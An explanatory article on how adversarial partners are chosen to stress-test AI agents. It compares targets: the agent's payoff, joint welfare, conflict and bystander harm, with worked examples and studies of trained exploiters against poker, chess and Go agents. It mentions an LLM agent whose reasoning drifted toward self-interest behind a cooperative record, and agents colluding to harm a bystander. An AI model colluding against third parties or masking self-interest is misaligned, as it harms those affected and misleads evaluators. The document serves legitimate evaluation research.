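# Worst for Whom: What an Adversarial Partner Should Minimise When AI Agents Are Evaluated

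## Agents, partners, payoffs and worst cases

In the evaluation of AI agents, an adversarial partner is another agent that testers choose or train to make an interaction go badly. An AI agent, for this purpose, is a system that takes actions of its own toward some goal: it negotiates a price, steers a robot, sends messages. Many of the actions that matter for safety involve other agents, so testers put the agent into a shared situation with someone else and watch what it does. The agent whose behaviour they are testing is the evaluated agent. A partner is any other agent that acts in the interaction, friendly or hostile, and a bystander is someone whom the interaction affects but who takes no action in it. (Papers also call the evaluated agent the focal or ego agent, and call a partner a co-player, opponent or teammate.)

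An interaction can go badly for the evaluated agent, its partner, both, or a bystander, and a partner that causes one of these outcomes may not cause another. Game theory has terms to distinguish them.

### Games and policies

In mathematics, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a standard textbook, defines the simplest kind by a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of actions to represent how good that outcome is for that player. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. Adding 100 to all of one player's payoffs, or doubling them, does not change that player's decision problem.

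A policy is a rule for acting. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of how agents learn from reward, defines it as a function that takes the agent's internal state and returns an action. In a game played once, a policy is an action or a probability for each possible action. In a repeated game, it can depend on everything that has happened so far. Tit-for-tat, for instance, repeats the partner's action from the previous round. A language model with fixed instructions is also a policy, since it turns the conversation so far into probabilities for what to write next.

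### Conflict and common interest

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example is a penalty kick, where the kicker scores only by shooting to one side while the goalkeeper jumps to the other. In a common-payoff game, by contrast, all players receive the same payoff whatever happens. An example is two drivers who meet on a road in a country without traffic rules. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise.

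Mixed-motive games lie between the two, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a wife and husband want to see a film together but prefer different films. Seeing her favourite together gives her 2 and him 1, seeing his gives her 1 and him 2, and going separately gives both nothing. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that handle images as well as text, sorts its games into the same three categories. Its cooperative games include the card game Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked.

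How precisely a tester must define "adversarial" depends on the type of game. A goalkeeper who wants to save the shot behaves identically to one who wants to make the kicker miserable, so in a two-player zero-sum game, training a partner to win also produces the most harmful partner. A driver who wanted to hurt the other driver would have to hurt himself equally. In the film game, selfishness and spite lead to different behaviour. A selfish husband would be glad of company at either film, whereas a spiteful one would try to avoid his wife, even though this would spoil his own evening. A tester who asks for an adversarial husband therefore has to specify whether he should maximise his own payoff or minimise his wife's.

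### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker soon added the story of a prosecutor who holds two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. The payoffs below are the usual ones, as in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each table entry gives the evaluated agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

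| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluated agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Evaluated agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the other player. Here, the best response to a partner that cooperates is to defect, which earns 5 instead of 3. Defecting is also the best response to a partner that defects, since it earns 1 instead of 0. The same holds for the partner, so two players who each give their best response get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. In most games, the best response depends on what the other player does. For the two drivers, it is to match the other driver's choice.

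An agent's maximin value is the highest payoff it can guarantee without knowing what its partner will do. The agent finds this value by working out the lowest payoff any partner could give it under each policy, then choosing the policy for which that payoff is highest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest payoff is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Mixing the two does not help. An agent that cooperates with probability p expects 5 − 2p against a cooperating partner and 1 − p against a defecting one. The defecting partner is always worse for the agent, and 1 − p is largest when p is zero. The maximin value is therefore 1, and the agent secures it by defecting.

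In other games, the best guarantee requires a random choice. If the wife goes to her own favourite with probability q, she expects 2q if her husband goes there and 1 − q if he goes to the other film. The smaller of the two is largest at q = 1/3, which guarantees her 2/3. Under this safest policy, she goes to the film she likes less two times out of three, and she is guaranteed less than the 1 she would get by agreeing to his choice. An agent that plays for such a guarantee can therefore lose payoff when its partner is not hostile.

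Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain the maximin value by imagining that the agent commits to a policy first, and that the others observe it and then choose whatever hurts the agent most. An adversarial test is similar. The evaluated agent's policy is already fixed, and the tester searches for the partner that harms it most. If the partner found this way lowers the agent's payoff below the maximin value, the shortfall is the agent's exploitability.

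### Adding up the payoffs

Testers often care about how well the players do as a group. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to measure this with a single number. The first adds the players' payoffs. The second takes the payoff of the player who does worst. The third, the Nash product, multiplies the players' gains, where a player's gain is their payoff minus the lowest payoff they could get anywhere in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that lowest payoff is 0, and the three measures are as follows.

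| Outcome | Sum | Lowest payoff | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| One defects alone | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The starting point from which the Nash product measures gains can change how it ranks outcomes. Murphy gives a version that multiplies the raw payoffs, and also gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 for mutual silence and −3 for mutual confession, counted in years of prison. Multiplying those payoffs directly scores mutual silence at 1 and mutual confession at 9, even though both players do better under mutual silence. Measuring gains from the worst sentence, −5, corrects the order, with 16 for mutual silence and 4 for mutual confession.

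Cobben and colleagues found that the three measures give the same best outcome in 90% of their scenarios. All the exceptions come from Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and each would like the other to swerve. The sum is often as high when one driver swerves as when both do, while the other two measures are higher when both swerve. They therefore report only the sum, which is reasonable for a benchmark that rewards the best outcome. A search for the worst partner depends on which outcome is worst, and the measures differ on that even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The worst outcome is mutual defection by the sum, but by the lowest payoff or the Nash product it is the one in which a single player defects and the other gets nothing.

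The sum depends on the scale of each player's payoffs, which is arbitrary because multiplying them all by 1,000 doesn't change their meaning. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare adding different players' payoffs to adding payments in different currencies without knowing the exchange rate. Some comparisons don't depend on scale, such as mutual cooperation being better than mutual defection because both players are better off. The Nash product also avoids the problem, since multiplying one player's payoffs multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The sum remains the usual choice, and joint welfare below means the sum of the evaluated agent's and the partner's payoffs, excluding bystanders', unless the text names another measure.

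### Dispositions and capabilities

An agent's capabilities are what it can do, and its dispositions, which many papers call propensities, are what it tends to do across situations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, lists vengefulness, spite and attachment to a particular idea of fairness among the dispositions worth measuring. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites several sources, including the European Union's AI Code of Practice, that now recommend looking at propensities to explain and predict what AI systems do.

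Results from *GT-HARMBENCH* illustrate the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. The benchmark consists of 1,535 short high-stakes scenarios, each with the structure of a simple game. In one, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing a rival to deploy them. Cobben and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 language models and counted how often each chose the action that maximises the sum of payoffs. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time in scenarios without any conflict of interest and 88% of the time in pure coordination problems, but only 2% of the time in Prisoner's Dilemmas, where Claude 4.5 Opus did so 98% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. Grok could evidently find the jointly best action when it had no incentive to choose another, so its 2% seems to reflect a tendency rather than an inability.

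More capability generally means a better result. A disposition can be too strong as well as too weak, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build their measurements around this. One of their test questions offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance or $500 with a 1% chance. On average the middle option pays $15, the certain one $10 and the long shot $5, so a timid agent and a reckless agent both get it wrong. They make the probability of success proportional to

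σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the agent's disposition, l and u are the lower and upper edges of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and σ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. If there is no such thing as too much, the second factor becomes 1 and the usual formula for a capability is left. Across six families of models, dispositions that they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and dispositions and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. Cooperation was not among the four dispositions they tried, which were risk aversion, introversion, a bias between red and blue, and a readiness to pronounce on things one does not know.

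An agent that cooperates with everyone gets a payoff of 0 against every defector it meets, and the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that anyone would deploy such an agent in most settings. The foundation asks for dispositions that still lead to mutually beneficial outcomes when "exploiter agents" are present.

It may be impossible to tell whether an agent has such a disposition from its dealings with cooperative partners. For example, an agent playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma might always cooperate, play tit-for-tat (opening with cooperation), or cooperate until its partner first defects and then defect in every later round. With a partner that always cooperates, all three policies cooperate in every round and score 30 points. If the partner instead defects once, in round three, the first policy keeps cooperating, tit-for-tat defects in round four and then returns to cooperation,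 and the third policy defects in all seven remaining rounds. Testers should use difficult partners mainly because an agent's forgiveness or vengefulness shows only after a partner defects.

Sometimes the situation itself gives an agent an occasion to act selfishly. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a language-model agent would have seemed highly cooperative over the first nine rounds, while its written reasoning shifted steadily toward self-interest as the end approached. This is one episode, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but it illustrates how little a record of cooperation may prove.

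Typical partners still belong in the test, because most of an agent's dealings may be with them and treating a fair partner badly is also a failure. Powers and Shoham, two computer scientists at Stanford University, proposed a standard for learning agents that covers both typical and worst-case partners. Against a class of opponents that the tester specifies, the agent should come close to the payoff of a best response. Against any other opponent, it should get at least about its maximin value. When it meets a copy of itself, it should do nearly as well as possible while still meeting those two requirements. Tests of language models also mix different kinds of partner. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) places the evaluated agent among naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. *Risk Analysis Techniques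 for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a negotiation test in which six agents bargain over five issues under cooperative, greedy or saboteur conditions.

No such list of partners is complete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent in an open environment may meet an unbounded set of partners, and that simulated partners may not behave like those it meets in use. Test results can also depend on which agents are paired, as *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports for persuasion, deception and coercion. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) warns that behaviour in a simplified game may not carry over to other settings at all, though it expects later models to have more persistent dispositions. One way to deal with an open-ended list is to search for the worst partner, which removes the need to list the rest but works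 only if "worst" has a definite meaning.

If the evaluated agent always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner that hurts it most also defects. Compared with a cooperating partner, this partner cuts the agent's payoff from 5 to 1 and the sum of both payoffs from 5 to 2. But it raises the lower payoff from 0 to 1, so a tester who judges by the lower payoff would have to call the cooperating partner the worst case. The payoff table also leaves out any effect on bystanders. The tester therefore has to decide whom the partner should be difficult for before looking for one.

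## What an adversarial partner can be chosen to minimise

When the evaluated agent's policy is fixed, finding a difficult partner becomes a problem with a single decision-maker. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this to train opponents for simulated robots. Because the victim robot's policy never changed, its reactions were part of the environment, like gravity or friction, and an ordinary learning algorithm could look for the opponent policy that scored highest. Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed policy is a realistic assumption because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

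A fixed policy can still respond to events within an interaction, as tit-for-tat does. The simplification fails only if the policy changes during the search. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classes it as exact for fixed opponents and false when all the agents are learning at once.

### Five targets

A search needs a quantity to maximise or minimise. Let x be a partner's policy, and let A(x), P(x) and B(x) be the average payoffs of the evaluated agent, the partner and a bystander when the agent meets x. Let C(x) be the probability of conflict, in which the players take actions against each other that reduce payoffs. The search can look for any of the following among the partners that the tester allows.

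| Adversarial target | Partner that the search looks for |
|---|---|
| The agent's payoff | the x with the lowest A(x) |
| The partner's own payoff | the x with the highest P(x) |
| Joint welfare | the x with the lowest A(x) + P(x) |
| Conflict | the x with the highest C(x) |
| A bystander's payoff | the x with the lowest B(x) |

A partner that maximises its own payoff is merely selfish, and any harm it does is a by-product. Testers use such partners because many real competitors behave this way. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), a set of negotiation games for language models, separates selfishness from malice. One condition has greedy negotiators, and another has a negotiator that tries to isolate one party by pushing for deals that party will oppose.

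Conflict is an event, so the tester has to define which actions count as conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, records whether language models attack or show restraint. The probability of conflict does not measure its severity, so a scuffle counts the same as a war.

The bystander target depends only on what happens to the bystander, whatever the participants intended. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) similarly defines collusion by harm to other agents or outside parties, without requiring intent or secrecy. The buyers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) lose when sellers collude, but they also place bids, so they are not bystanders in the sense used here.

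Each target requires different information. To minimise A(x), the searcher must observe the agent's payoff or find a substitute for it. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an outside attacker can't see this payoff, so they instead reward the attacker for visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victim and delays to its task. An evaluator usually defines the agent's payoff and so can observe it, but may know much less about the partner's payoff or the bystander's.

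All five quantities are averages, so a partner that picks one of several policies at random before the interaction starts scores the weighted average of their scores, which is never lower than the lowest of them. A partner searching for the worst case against a fixed agent therefore does not need to randomise, although an agent seeking a guarantee may need to, as the wife did in the film game.

### When two targets lead to the same partner

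In a two-player zero-sum game, A(x) + P(x) = 0 for every partner, so P(x) = −A(x). The partner with the highest payoff is therefore the one that leaves the agent with the lowest. Joint welfare is 0 for every partner, so minimising it cannot distinguish one partner from another. The same reasoning applies if the payoffs always sum to another constant c, because then P(x) = c − A(x).

Much of the research on adversarial partners is limited to such games. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) uses them for their "obvious adversarial goals" and sets the adversary's reward to the negative of the victim's. Gleave and colleagues kept to them because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving.

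In a common-payoff game, the partner's payoff P(x) equals the agent's payoff A(x), so joint welfare is 2A(x), and minimising it gives the same partner as minimising the agent's payoff. A selfish partner, which maximises its own payoff, also maximises the agent's and is therefore an ideal teammate. If the evaluated agent is a driver who keeps left, the selfish partner keeps left too, while the partner that minimises the agent's payoff keeps right and collides with it.

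These proofs involve only A(x) and P(x). Two robots may or may not trample the spectators, whether they are in a zero-sum race or share every reward.

Players can be complete opponents even if their payoffs don't add up to a constant. Suppose that whenever one player prefers one prospect to another, the other player prefers the reverse, and that this holds for gambles as well as certain outcomes. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended earlier proofs that the payoffs must then satisfy

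P = −αA + β, with α > 0.

The partner that maximises its own payoff still minimises the agent's. But joint welfare is now (1 − α)A + β, so the partner that minimises it gives the agent the least if α is 1/2 and the most if α is 2. These two cases differ only in the unit of the partner's payoffs, so the result of a joint-welfare search in such a game depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

The condition on gambles is necessary. Suppose three outcomes give the agent 0, 2 or 3 and the partner 0, −2 or −10 respectively, so that the players rank them in opposite orders. One partner policy is a gamble that gives the agent 0 or 3 with equal probability, and another always gives it 2. The gamble is worth 1.5 to the agent and −5 to the partner on average, while the certain outcome is worth 2 and −2. A partner minimising the agent's expected payoff would therefore choose the gamble, even though the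 certain outcome is better for the partner itself.

The choice of units matters less when interests agree. If P = αA + β, joint welfare A + P is (1 + α)A + β, which is lowest where A is lowest for any α > 0.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reports that in one well-known classification, the vast majority of games are mixed-motive or pure common interest rather than zero-sum. Even games that look zero-sum may not be. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that designers often give both players the same reward for a draw, and add rewards for natural movement or penalties for breaking rules. An adversary that maximises its own reward could then raise its score by moving more naturally, without harming its opponent.

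Guo and colleagues therefore trained their adversary to maximise P(x) − A(x), the gap between the players. Across four simulated-robot games and the strategy game StarCraft II, this adversary generally won more often than one that maximised only its own reward. Economists and psychologists also recognise this motive, and *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a player with such preferences as competitive. As Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) note in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, subtracting the other player's payoff turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one, because one player's gap is always the negative of the other's.

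The gap is still a different target from the agent's payoff. If the agent gets 3 and the partner gets 9, the gap is wider than if the agent gets 0 and the partner gets 5, although the agent does worse in the second case. In a common-payoff game the gap is always 0, so it cannot be used to distinguish a good teammate from a disastrous one.

### Four partners for one agent

Suppose two building firms use AI agents to negotiate how to split a renovation and its fee. The homeowner has already agreed to the price and takes no part in the talks, so she is a bystander. The evaluated agent works for one firm. It accepts poor terms rather than lose a job, retaliates when a partner provokes it, and agrees to any plan that pays both firms more.

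The fair partner splits the work and the fee evenly. The grabber insists on most of the fee, and the haggling wastes a little time. The provoker breaks small promises until the agent retaliates, and the resulting dispute hurts the provoker's firm most. The colluder proposes leaving out the waterproofing, which earns each firm an extra £1,000 and costs the homeowner £12,000 in repairs. The payoffs are in thousands of pounds, and 0 for the homeowner means she gets the job she paid for.

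| Partner | Agent | Partner | Bystander | Agent + partner | All three | Agent + bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Grabber | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Provoker | 2 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Colluder | 5 | 5 | −12 | 10 | −2 | −7 |

The grabber is worst for the agent, the provoker is worst for the pair, and the colluder is worst for the bystander. The colluder is the best of the four for both the agent and the pair, so a tester who searched for a low agent payoff or low joint welfare would discard it first.

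Every row depends on how this particular agent behaves. If it refused to leave out the waterproofing and both firms then did the job properly, the colluder's row would be identical to the fair partner's. Similarly, the provoker might do little harm to an agent that didn't react to broken promises. The worst partner for one agent can be harmless to another, so the search has to start again for each agent.

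Of the four partners, the grabber gets the highest payoff and leaves the agent with the lowest, but the partner that gains the most isn't always the worst for the agent. A spiteful partner might give up half of the grabber's gain to leave the agent with nothing, in a way the agent doesn't notice. With payoffs of (0, 3, 0), it would be the worst partner for the agent, while the grabber would still do best for itself.

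The partner with the highest conflict probability can also differ from the one that gives the lowest joint welfare. The provoker's payoffs of 2 and −3 could be averages: half of the negotiations are peaceful and give each firm 4, and half end in a dispute that gives the agent 0 and the provoker −10. A quarrelsome partner that started a minor dispute every time, with payoffs of (3, 3, 0), would have a conflict probability of 1 instead of 1/2. With all six partners in the set, each of the five targets leads to a different partner.

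Older research on traffic and computer networks also distinguishes selfish from malicious players. *The Price of Malice* measures how much efficiency a system of selfish players loses when some players are malicious, using a game in which computers decide whether to install antivirus software. In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008), selfish players minimise their own delays and malicious players try only to disturb the others. Gairing found that malicious players can sometimes lower the total cost of the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the other players can adjust to the expectation of malice. An evaluated agent with a fixed policy cannot adjust, so no other partner leaves it worse off than the one that minimises its payoff.

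### How units change the worst partner

Suppose that, with the original four partners, the partner's firm records its payoffs in tens of thousands of pounds while the agent's stay in thousands. The deals are the same, but the grabber's 6 becomes 0.6 and the provoker's −3 becomes −0.3. The sums are now 1.6 with the grabber and 1.7 with the provoker, so the grabber appears to be worst for the pair.

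In general, multiplying the partner's payoffs by k gives a sum of 1 + 6k with the grabber and 2 − 3k with the provoker. The grabber has the lower sum when

1 + 6k < 2 − 3k, that is, when k < 1/9.

The grabber remains the worst partner for the agent at every k because A(x) does not contain the partner's payoffs. For the same reason, the colluder remains worst for the bystander.

When payoffs are in money, the tester can convert the figures, but the payoffs of AI agents often have no common unit. One agent's payoff may be a score in a game and the other's a customer's satisfaction rating. Watching how the agents behave doesn't reveal how to convert them either. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) lists changes to a player's payoffs that leave a game's equilibria unchanged, including multiplying them all by a positive number and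 adding an amount that depends only on what the other players do.

The added amount matters even to a tester who cares only about the agent's payoff. Suppose the agent's firm receives a £5,000 hardship payment whenever the agent is paired with a grabber. The agent has no reason to act differently, since the payment doesn't depend on its response. But its payoff with the grabber rises from 1 to 6, and the provoker becomes the worst partner for it. The tester therefore can't infer from the agent's choices which partner it would rather have, only which action it prefers with a given partner.

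Rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 can make the ranking of two partners depend on which other partners are tested. In the example, the agent's payoffs span 4 and the partner's span 9, so rescaling amounts to setting k = 4/9, and the provoker stays worst for the pair. But if the tester added a partner whose own payoff could fall to −31, without widening the agent's range, the partner's payoffs would span 37. Then k would be 4/37, just under 1/9, and the grabber would rank below the provoker although neither one's results had changed.

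Rescaling one player's payoffs does not change which outcome the Nash product of the players' gains selects. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that the sum makes the same choice after a constant is added to one party's payoffs. The Nash product is a poor tool for finding the *worst* outcome, though. If gains are measured from each player's lowest payoff among the four partners, any partner that takes either player to its minimum scores 0, however well the other player does. The products are 21 for the fair partner, 32 for the colluder and 0 for both the grabber and the provoker.

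The choice among these measures also affects which behaviour a tester regards as cooperative. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a game in which two players can agree on payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2), and get nothing if they fail to agree. Maximising the sum of payoffs selects (4, 1), while maximising the lowest payoff selects (2, 2). A fair coin toss between them gives (3, 1.5) on average, which has the highest product of payoffs. Two agents that follow different standards can fail to agree without either being hostile, so a search for low joint welfare could find such a partner as easily as a provoker.

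Some philosophers and economists doubt that anyone can compare payoffs between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that such comparisons have "no meaning", and contrasts it with Amartya Sen's argument that a planner ranking social outcomes may need them. On Arrow's view, a tester could still say that the provoker is worse for the pair than the fair partner, because both firms do worse with the provoker. But there would be no answer to whether the provoker is worse for the pair than the grabber, because the agent's firm does better with the provoker and the partner's firm does better with the grabber.

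### Whose payoffs to count

Joint welfare leaves the homeowner out. Adding her payoff makes the colluder worst overall, at −2 against the provoker's −1.

Small changes to the numbers would reverse this result. The provoker would be worst again if the repairs cost less than £11,000 instead of £12,000, or if the partner's payoffs were multiplied by a factor k greater than 9/8, since the colluder's total is −7 + 5k and the provoker's is 2 − 3k. The number of bystanders also matters. A shortcut that costs one homeowner £500 is a minor harm, but the same shortcut across a thousand homes costs £500,000.

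A tester could instead count only the agent and the bystanders. The colluder is then worst, at −7, and stays worst as long as a pound to the homeowner counts for more than a third as much as a pound to the agent's firm. The unit of the partner's payoff no longer matters. Leaving out the partner's payoff makes sense when the partner is only a test script, whose "payoff" is a number the tester made up, or when it represents a thief, whose profit should not offset the victim's loss.

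But a partner may be acting for a customer or another firm. In the example, leaving out the partner's payoff makes the provoker look less harmful than the grabber, because most of the loss from the dispute falls on the provoker's own firm. An agent that responded to small slights by ruining its partners could pass a test that ignored the partner's payoff. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) separates the welfare of agents from that of their principals, the people or organisations they act for. This suggests that a workable rule is to count the partner's side when the partner represents someone whose interests matter, using that person's payoff instead of the reward the software was trained on.

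Testers can also score agents without adding up payoffs. The contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* scored an agent by the share of participants who played jointly cooperative strategies, partly to avoid comparing welfare. The designers had to decide beforehand which strategies were cooperative. If they classed the waterproofing deal as cooperation between the firms, the colluder and the agent would both get full marks.

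In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) train language models to play games, with separate penalties for exploitability, collusion and harm to others. They use different pools of partners to estimate the exploitability and collusion penalties. The exploitability penalty measures the advantage that adversarial opponents gain, so an opponent that provoked the agent but lost more than the agent did would not raise it. The penalty for harm to others measures lost welfare in social dilemmas and how often negotiations break down, both of which are harms to the participants themselves.

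They also rescale payoffs to make the penalty weights comparable across games. Each game has one factor for all its payoffs, so the exchange rate between its players doesn't change. The weights set a second exchange rate, between kinds of harm. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the weights are 2.4 for exploitability, 1.0 for collusion and 1.8 for outside costs. Training needs such weights because it optimises a single number. An evaluator can report the worst partner for the agent, the pair and the bystander separately, in which case only the result for the pair needs an exchange rate.

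## Partners that minimise the evaluated agent's payoff

Testers who want to know how well an agent protects its own payoff look for the partner that minimises it. They usually report the result as the agent's exploitability, but papers use that word for three different quantities, which are equivalent in two-player zero-sum games but can differ widely in mixed-motive ones.

### Three meanings of exploitability

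The agent's shortfall, the meaning introduced earlier, is how far its worst partner can push its payoff below its maximin value v:

v − min A(x), taken over all partners x.

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) uses the word this way for two-player zero-sum games. It has the same meaning below unless stated otherwise.

The exploiter's gain is what the partner wins by playing its best response to the agent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents that learn to punish weak play, reports the most a perfect opponent could win per hand from each of several fixed players. Outside poker, testers need a baseline, such as what the partner would have earned by playing normally.

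The deviation gain is measured for a pair of policies. To compute it, the tester switches each player in turn to a best response while keeping the other player's policy fixed, then adds the two gains. The total, called NashConv, is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Many papers divide this total by the number of players.

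In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's shortfall equals the exploiter's gain over its own maximin value, because the exploiter gains whatever the agent loses. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) shows that the deviation gain in these games is also the sum of the two players' shortfalls. Suppose the agent always plays rock and its partner always plays scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. A good opponent could hold either player to −1, which is 1 below the 0 that random play guarantees, so the shortfalls add up to 2. The agent is already winning and would gain nothing by switching, while the partner would gain 2 by switching to paper, so the deviation gain is also 2.

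Results from poker show the same agreement. In Leduc, a miniature form of poker, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports a total shortfall of 4.74 when a player that acts at random takes both seats, or 2.37 per seat. *AlphaExploitem* reports that a perfect opponent wins 2.375 from a random player.

Researchers often treat the quantities as one because they agree in these games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes exploitability as a policy's deficit against an optimal adversary but calculates it from deviation gains. The mismatch is harmless in two-player poker. *Student of Games* (2021), which also uses the deviation formula, warns that the guarantees of a Nash equilibrium mean less outside two-player zero-sum games.

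### A spiteful buyer

Suppose the evaluated agent sells machine parts. It can ship an order on trust or ask for a deposit, which takes both sides some time. The buyer can accept the delivery or refuse it. A buyer that refuses also hurts itself, because it still needs the parts. The first case is a buyer that minimises the agent's payoff.

| | Buyer accepts | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent ships on trust** | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
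| **Agent asks for a deposit** | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |

The agent can guarantee itself 2 by asking for a deposit, which is more than it can guarantee by shipping on trust or by mixing the two policies. If it ships on trust, a spiteful buyer can leave it with 0, a shortfall of 2. But a selfish buyer accepts, because accepting earns the buyer 4 and refusing earns 1, so the buyer doesn't profit from exploiting the agent. Trust and acceptance also form a Nash equilibrium, since the agent would get only 3 by asking an accepting buyer for a deposit.

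An agent that always asks for a deposit has no shortfall, but its deviation gain with an accepting buyer is 1 because the agent would do better to ship on trust. The table below adds two cooperators from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector raises its payoff from 3 to 5.

| Agent and its usual partner | Agent's shortfall | Exploiter's gain | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting seller, accepting buyer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
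| Deposit-taking seller, accepting buyer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A deviation gain of zero therefore does not protect an agent from spite. *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies* (2021) reports the same problem in a model of cryptocurrency mining, where griefing is a prevalent threat at the Nash equilibria. Griefing means accepting a loss to cause others a larger one.

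### Estimating exploitability with a trained partner

A computer can find the exact worst partner for a Leduc player in about 30 microseconds. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for the same calculation, so Timbers and colleagues proposed training a partner instead. They freeze the evaluated agent, as Gleave and colleagues did with their robots, and let a learner play against it repeatedly. Before each move, the learner looks ahead through possible continuations and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It can also use the frozen agent's policy to work out how likely the agent is to hold each hand. The network learns from the results.

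The trained partner is one of all possible partners, so the agent's average payoff against it cannot be below the true minimum over all possible partners. The estimated shortfall is therefore a lower bound on the real one, apart from the sampling error of averaging a limited number of games.

The bound can be tight or loose. Against a random Leduc player, the learner with a neural network found 86% of the known exploitability. In a larger poker game, it found 99% of the exploitability of a random player but only 69% for a player that always calls, which is one of the simplest possible poker policies. An older method, whose hand-written poker rules assume that the opponent will call, found 65% for the random player and 99% for the caller. A tester who used either method alone would have missed about a third of one player's weakness.

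In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained partners against their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself. A partner learned to beat the agent at an early stage of the agent's training, but none did once the agent had trained for twice as long. They suspect that the partner never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The agent still had weaknesses, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, and could not beat level 0 without look-ahead.

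In Go, the same method beat an agent that had won every game against two established Go programs. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. The agent assigned a high probability to having won, but the exploiter won because the software counted stones that human players would have removed as dead. Whether this is a real weakness depends on the scoring rules the agent will play under. The more the agent looked ahead, the longer the exploiter took to learn how to beat it. Timbers and colleagues argue that this difficulty is informative, because exploitability alone doesn't distinguish a strong chess player with one losing line from a player that always resigns.

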